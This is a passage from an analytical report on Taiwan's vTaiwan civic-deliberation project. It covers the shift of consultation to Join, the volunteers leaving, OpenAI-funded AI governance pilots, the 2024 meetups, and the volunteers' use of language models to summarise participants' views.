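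Join therefore placed a stronger obligation on officials than vTaiwan did, because they had to reply to a petition with 5,000 signatures whether or not a minister took an interest. It was weaker at discussion. Bertelsmann Stiftung found little in-depth exchange in the petition process, and considered the threshold low enough to let through petitions whose supporters were all much alike. The participation officers' meetings partly made up for this, but only for the two cases a month that the officers picked. The government did not have to do what people asked in either channel.

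These channels explain part of vTaiwan's decline. An official with a contested question could now take it to colleagues who knew how ministries worked, which must have felt safer than handing it to volunteers on a live stream. But most of the officers' cases seem to have begun as Join petitions, and Tang described the cases as mostly new, so the officers did not simply take over vTaiwan's work. vTaiwan had specialised in draft rules for new technology, which rarely begin as petitions with 5,000 signatures.

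Much of that work probably went to regulatory sandboxes. Besides the one for fintech, Tang listed sandboxes for self-driving vehicles, 5G and platform businesses, and said they had all grown out of vTaiwan and now had their own stakeholder talks outside it. A company with a new idea could apply to one of these instead of waiting for a national consultation. But while sandboxes suit a firm that wants to try something out, they are of little use for deciding whether the state should issue everyone an electronic identity card.

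Join also drew criticism, despite its reach. *Digital Democratic Governance* (Chen et al., 2023), a study the cabinet commissioned from National Chengchi University, concludes that Join gave citizens another channel but also became an additional task for officials. It also concludes that the hope that technology would bring more direct democracy had not come true.

### Volunteers who moved on

By January 2020, Tang said, vTaiwan was on about its fourth generation of hosts, and none of the people who had sketched the original process still took part regularly. Tang considered this a strength because newcomers could redesign the process without asking permission, and the code and meeting notes were available to them.

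Judging by the July 2018 chat log, notes and code would not have been enough to run a case with ministries. The volunteers chased officials for guest lists and had to find a new date for an open data meeting because most of the people they wanted were at a conference in Georgia. When an outside research team told them that the next session differed greatly from what it had prepared for, the volunteers agreed to find both the topics and the participants. One volunteer expected to miss an evening meeting because of overtime at work. When a host with a year's experience left, the successor had to learn whom to call from scratch.

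In *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a report for the digital ministry, Liu and Chiang (2024) describe the same weakness across g0v. The community has no pay and little formal structure, so it struggles to keep long-term contributors. Some projects run short of experienced people, and the departure of a prominent member always has an effect.

Most of vTaiwan's remaining volunteers then left during the pandemic. In another transcript on archive.tw, Tang says that they moved to pandemic work in 2020, so that "only Join effectively remained". Plurality adds that participation fell because face-to-face meetings were interrupted, and that the process already demanded a great deal of volunteer effort.

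The pandemic can't have started the slowdown, because the count had already been flat for more than a year when Tang spoke in January 2020. The volunteers were still active then. They met every Wednesday, and some had just helped to check presidential candidates' statements live and to bring supporters of rival candidates together in person. It is hard to tell whether they turned to such projects because ministries brought them no cases, whether ministries stayed away because the volunteers had lost interest in rule-making, or both.

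Burnout is another plausible cause, because each case took a lot of unpaid work, but this is an inference. Tang's accounts establish that some people left and others moved to different projects. Volunteers who moved from consultations to pandemic work were evidently still willing to volunteer.

### Tang's defence: vTaiwan as a research arm

Tang did not regard the flat count as a failure. In the January 2020 conversation, Tang called vTaiwan the "research arm" and Join the arm that developed and deployed what worked. In Tang's view, once the volunteers had transferred something to Join, it was time for them to try something new. Tang said the government was "institutionalizing the parts that worked and forgetting about things that didn't work".

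The evidence for the transfer is good. Tang says that Join's petitions and collaborative meetings came directly from vTaiwan, and Liu and Chiang agree that Join adopted vTaiwan's essence. The participation officers had already handled more than twice as many cases as vTaiwan ever had. vTaiwan's own case count leaves out most of its effect on how Taiwan's government consults people.

The defence is less convincing as an account of vTaiwan's purpose. In the summary of their July 2018 working paper, the organisers said that vTaiwan was meant to reach rough consensus on national issues and craft "national digital legislation". Eighteen months later Tang, who co-wrote the paper, defined vTaiwan as "really just" a Wednesday evening meetup. Research may be a good use for a process that ministries had stopped using, but it was not the purpose the organisers had announced.

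The transfer also made the process somewhat less independent. Volunteers had run vTaiwan's discussions, but inside government, officials choose the cases and civil servants lead the meetings. That may work well for menstrual cups, but it is less reassuring for something like the identity cards, where critics objected to how a ministry had handled its own plan. A petition could have gotten them a reply from officials, but not a discussion run by someone outside the government.

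The defence also leaves the question of binding force unsettled. Join's guaranteed reply improved on a minister's personal promise, but it covered petitions on Join, not vTaiwan's results. Tang told Noveck and Gambrell that "without binding power there really is nothing left to such collective intelligence devices", and conceded in the same conversation that vTaiwan was closer to the civic-technology community than to any minister until a law gave it that power.

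## vTaiwan as a volunteer project without government backing, 2023 to 2026

### Recursive Public

With ministries bringing almost no new cases, the volunteers found their next large project abroad. In 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, funded ten teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. vTaiwan was on one team with Chatham House, a British think tank, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. Each grant was worth $100,000, according to Granted's listing *Democratic Inputs to AI*, which quotes OpenAI's call for proposals.

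The team called its pilot Recursive Public because it wanted the results of each deliberation to feed into the next. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports 528 participants in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan. It also reports that "700+" people took part online, so the three figures probably include people who joined twice or signed up without voting.

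The Taiwanese group used Polis to discuss whether AI systems should answer questions about matters such as women's rights differently in different cultures. About 40 people then met in person in September 2023. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they could not agree on who should. The international group had reached at least 70 percent agreement on 307 of 389 statements about broad priorities, while the youth group did so on only 2 of 51 statements about cultural differences. Devine and colleagues infer that consensus may break down on narrower questions. Narrowness can't be the whole explanation, because the Taiwanese group discussed the same narrow question and reached that level of agreement on 43 of 75 statements.

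Devine and colleagues concede that the pilot lacked "a robust decision-making end point", which they say Taiwan's parliament had traditionally provided. That overstates the strength of the old process, but ministries did at least have to respond to participants. The pilot team sent its results to OpenAI and recommended that the company stay in touch with participants.

Some volunteers had doubts about their sponsor, OpenAI. In the November 2023 chat log, one shared an article arguing that the company's approach might conflict with democratic values, and another replied that they had wondered about the same thing (g0v, 2023). That month the volunteers also looked for projects in Taiwan, talking to a think tank under the government's science council and to the Judicial Reform Foundation, a campaign group, about guidelines for the courts' use of generative AI.

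### A small team with some money

The OpenAI project left vTaiwan with about NT$640,000 (roughly $20,000), the community's first money of its own. The volunteers had no procedure for spending it, according to a chat log from the following March (g0v, 2024). Four people met online to discuss the question.

The same month, they noticed that the forthcoming book Plurality would describe vTaiwan's "relative decline", and discussed whether to suggest different wording. One proposed saying that vTaiwan had evolved into Join. Another objected that, as far as they remembered, the two had started at almost the same time, and that Join had copied foreign petition sites such as the White House's We the People. This recollection weakens Tang's claim that Join's petitions came directly from vTaiwan.

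In late 2024 the volunteers started a series of "issue meetups". Each combines an online poll, a talk by an expert or campaign group, and a discussion that people can join in person or online. vTaiwan's budget for the first five events was NT$50,000, mostly for rooms, speakers and advertising. The money left over from OpenAI was about twelve times that amount, so the volunteers were probably shorter of time than money.

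Peter Cui, who coordinates the project, says in People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* that five to seven active contributors design, run and analyse the events, which draw about 50 people each. Most participants are between 20 and 40, with higher education and good digital skills. The volunteers let people join online partly to reach other cities and backgrounds, but this does little for people who lack digital skills.

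vTaiwan's *20260318 小松* (2026), the notes of an online meeting on 18 March 2026, lists three participants. Attendance at a single meeting is a poor guide to the size of the community. The list of projects is more informative. The volunteers were rebuilding the website, testing a new video-meeting tool, planning further work on AI governance, and had applied to join a Mozilla Foundation programme on democracy and AI. They had also spoken to an Australian cryptographer and a Canadian journalist, and were due to talk to a German non-profit. Foreign interest had clearly outlasted the government's, since none of the projects was a consultation for a ministry.

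### The 2024 debate on institutionalisation

For the first meetup, on 12 November 2024, the volunteers voted to discuss whether central government should make online deliberation such as vTaiwan's a formal part of policymaking. They also asked which policies would suit it, and whether officials should decide when to hold a deliberation or a petition should trigger one.

vTaiwan (2024) records 56 participants in the Polis poll and 1,080 votes on 54 statements. The software put 35 people in one group and 6 in another, and probably left out the remaining 15 because they had voted on too few statements. The larger group generally agreed that institutionalising deliberation would help to make government more open. The smaller group was unsure or opposed. All six of its members agreed that no topic is unsuitable for deliberation, and the organisers concluded that they feared formal rules would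 make the process less free. Both groups thought that the government should fund deliberation properly and follow up on the results, and that turnout was a bad measure of success.

The poll can't show how many Taiwanese want deliberation written into law, because people who answer a vTaiwan poll about vTaiwan are likely to favour deliberation already, and a single vote changes the smaller group's result by 17 percentage points. The responses did reveal a practical difficulty, because a law on deliberation would have to specify which topics qualify, and some of the people keenest on deliberation did not want any topic ruled out.

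About twenty people came to the meeting. The main speaker, a professional facilitator known as Daming, described two obstacles. The first was that politicians at different levels of government compete for power, which can stop a deliberation from taking place or its results from being carried out. The second was weak rule of law, because even a strong consensus runs into trouble when it contradicts a government's existing plans. Participants gave the example of rural schools, where local governments had gone ahead with closures, citing a lack of funds, even though deliberations had recommended against them.

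A sound procedure and a representative group of participants also take a lot of time and money, so governments prefer cheaper forms of consultation. Politicians want to know whether deliberation will win votes or help sell a policy. Junior officials have deadlines and performance targets that a deliberation can put at risk.

Daming proposed a dedicated team spanning levels of government, a budget fixed by law, rewards for officials, and including deliberation in local governments' performance scores. These remedies address officials' incentives better than rivalry between politicians. Participants considered penalties for agencies that refuse to deliberate, but thought them workable only in theory. They also suggested requiring ministers to host a table at the event and either commit to the results or respond to them. This would have turned Jaclyn Tsai's personal promise into a legal duty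 and extended it to the results.

Another proposal was to start with one well-run deliberation on a suitable topic, so that a good experience would build demand for more. Taiwan had arguably tried this already with the Uber case, which was well known and at least partly successful but created no lasting duty. Participants doubted that legislators, who could create such a duty, would want to share their power. They thought it more realistic to persuade a few legislators to make their public hearings more deliberative, or to begin with local questions such as redesigning a park.

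Some participants argued that deliberation has purposes besides changing government, because it also helps the public understand an issue and gets people used to discussing one. Participants adopted this as one of the meeting's shared conclusions. It suited a group that had lost its access to ministries, though it wasn't necessarily wrong. They also agreed that deliberation without proper follow-through harms both participants and junior officials. The two conclusions are compatible only if organisers tell people beforehand not to expect a change in policy.

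### The AI roundtable

On 20 December 2024 the volunteers held a roundtable on regulating AI with the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet domain names. They measured whether the discussion changed people's minds.

Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, describe the method. First, 104 people voted on Polis, which sorted them into five groups. The organisers used ChatGPT to summarise how the groups differed, and chose the five statements that divided the groups most. Then 44 self-selected participants came to a workshop in Taipei. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard people with different opinions give their reasons, and rated it again. The organisers did not collect demographic data.

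The average rating on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69. The average on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data fell from −0.03 to −0.34, with 53.1 percent of voters changing their rating. Only 30 percent changed their rating on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market. The 53.1 percent figure fits 17 people out of 32, so about a quarter of those at the workshop probably did not rate the disclosure statement both times.

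Yang and Bachmann conclude that deliberation reduces polarisation and builds consensus, but their numbers support this only in part. They define their consensus index alongside the results as 1/(1 + standard deviation), where the standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread, though their methods section defines the index differently. For the statement on stereotypes, the index rose from 0.41 to 0.43, so the standard deviation fell only from about 1.4 to 1.3. Participants became more favourable on average but stayed nearly as divided. On disclosure, the spread shrank by a quarter, and participants moved slightly against the idea on average.

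The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of discussion from that of thinking about a statement twice. Yang and Bachmann also warn that showing votes live may have pushed people towards the prevailing opinion. The study is partly an inside account, because both authors advised on the design and Yang had attended vTaiwan's online meetings since at least November 2023.

Still, the roundtable offers better support than the November meeting did for the view that deliberation is worthwhile even if policy stays the same. In the closing survey, the statement that the discussion had helped people learn new perspectives scored 1.60 on the same scale, higher than any other statement. Many participants also changed their ratings, though nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

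### What AI did for a short-handed team

By 2025 the volunteers were using ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to summarise the views of each Polis group, find the most divisive opinions and help draft reports. Participants did not use these tools directly, but according to People Powered they voted on whether the summaries were accurate and could refuse to let AI generate new opinions from theirs. Cui says AI relieved the team of administrative chores and left more time for dealing with people. One participant said AI had helped her turn fragmented thoughts into a clear opinion.

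AI did worse when the volunteers used it to remove offensive or emotional wording from participants' statements. One statement contained the word 車手, literally "driver", which in Taiwan can also mean someone who withdraws cash for a fraud ring. The software replaced it with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local participants. Such changes matter in a Polis poll because people vote on the exact wording. Cui attributes these errors to a shortage of good training data in Traditional Chinese.

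Another g0v member had found a different fault in November 2023 while testing Talk to the City, a program that uses language models to group similar arguments. According to g0v's log, the program produced an impressive-looking map from 500 Join comments but did not give comments opposing same-sex marriage their own cluster. A summary that hides the opposing side could make a divided public appear to agree.

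AI also had little effect on vTaiwan's main problem, a shortage of officials willing to take part. It did not clear the backlog of writing either. In March 2026 the volunteers were still working on the full report of their meetup on fraud.

### Two claims of influence

The volunteers say they have influenced the debate on two laws. One is the AI Basic Act, which sets general principles for AI policy. In March 2025 the National Human Rights Commission, part of Taiwan's government watchdog, invited g0v to a session on AI and human rights for non-governmental organisations. The invitation arrived ten days before the session, according to g0v's *3/31 監察院國家人權委員會分眾座談*. vTaiwan presented what it had learned from the roundtable, and Cui says some of this feedback appears in the commission's recommendations on the draft act.

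Parliament passed the act on 23 December 2025, and the official text is dated 14 January 2026. Its principles include fairness and accountability, according to the digital ministry's *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, an assessment of AI's effects on human rights that parliament requested when it passed the act. The principles' resemblance to the roundtable's statements about stereotypes and about holding developers responsible for harm is weak evidence that vTaiwan influenced the act. Such principles are common in AI policy everywhere, and the government had published a draft for comment in July 2024, according to Wang (2025) in *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*. That was five months before the roundtable. After the act passed, the Judicial Reform Foundation still called for legal rights to be informed about automated decisions, to have them explained and to have a person review them.

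The other law is the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which parliament passed on 12 July 2024 (Chung 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). It requires banks to check suspicious customers more closely, keep transaction records and cooperate with the police, according to *清流雙月刊* (2025), a magazine of the justice ministry's Investigation Bureau. The volunteers worried that public anger about fraud had pushed human rights out of the debate. They held their event on the act months too late to change the bill. People Powered dates the event to December 2024, but vTaiwan's notes number it third in the series, so it probably took place after the AI roundtable.

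The volunteers then filed a proposal on Join, the government's platform, where they had to gather signatures like any other petitioner to get an official hearing. The proposal passed the 5,000-supporter threshold and led to a follow-up meeting planned for October 2025. vTaiwan's notes from March 2026 record no result from that meeting, so the hearing is the petition's only known result.

The government consulted the public about online scams through its own assembly. Tang says it sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people who resembled the wider population. They deliberated in groups of ten, and the government adopted a set of ideas that more than 85 percent supported, including making platforms share liability for fraud. Tang, who is not a neutral source, says that impersonation and deepfake advertisements fell by more than 90 percent in 2025, though the new rules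 may not explain the whole fall. Unlike vTaiwan's meetups, the assembly had a random sample and a government ready to act on the results.

Cui told People Powered that vTaiwan has no "concrete quantitative data" on how many policies it has shaped. The volunteers instead look for policymakers who mention their discussions, agencies that invite them to further consultations, and proposals that gain support on Join. These are signs of attention, but an agency can invite a group without changing any policy. Cui's answer is still more careful than the old 80 percent claim.
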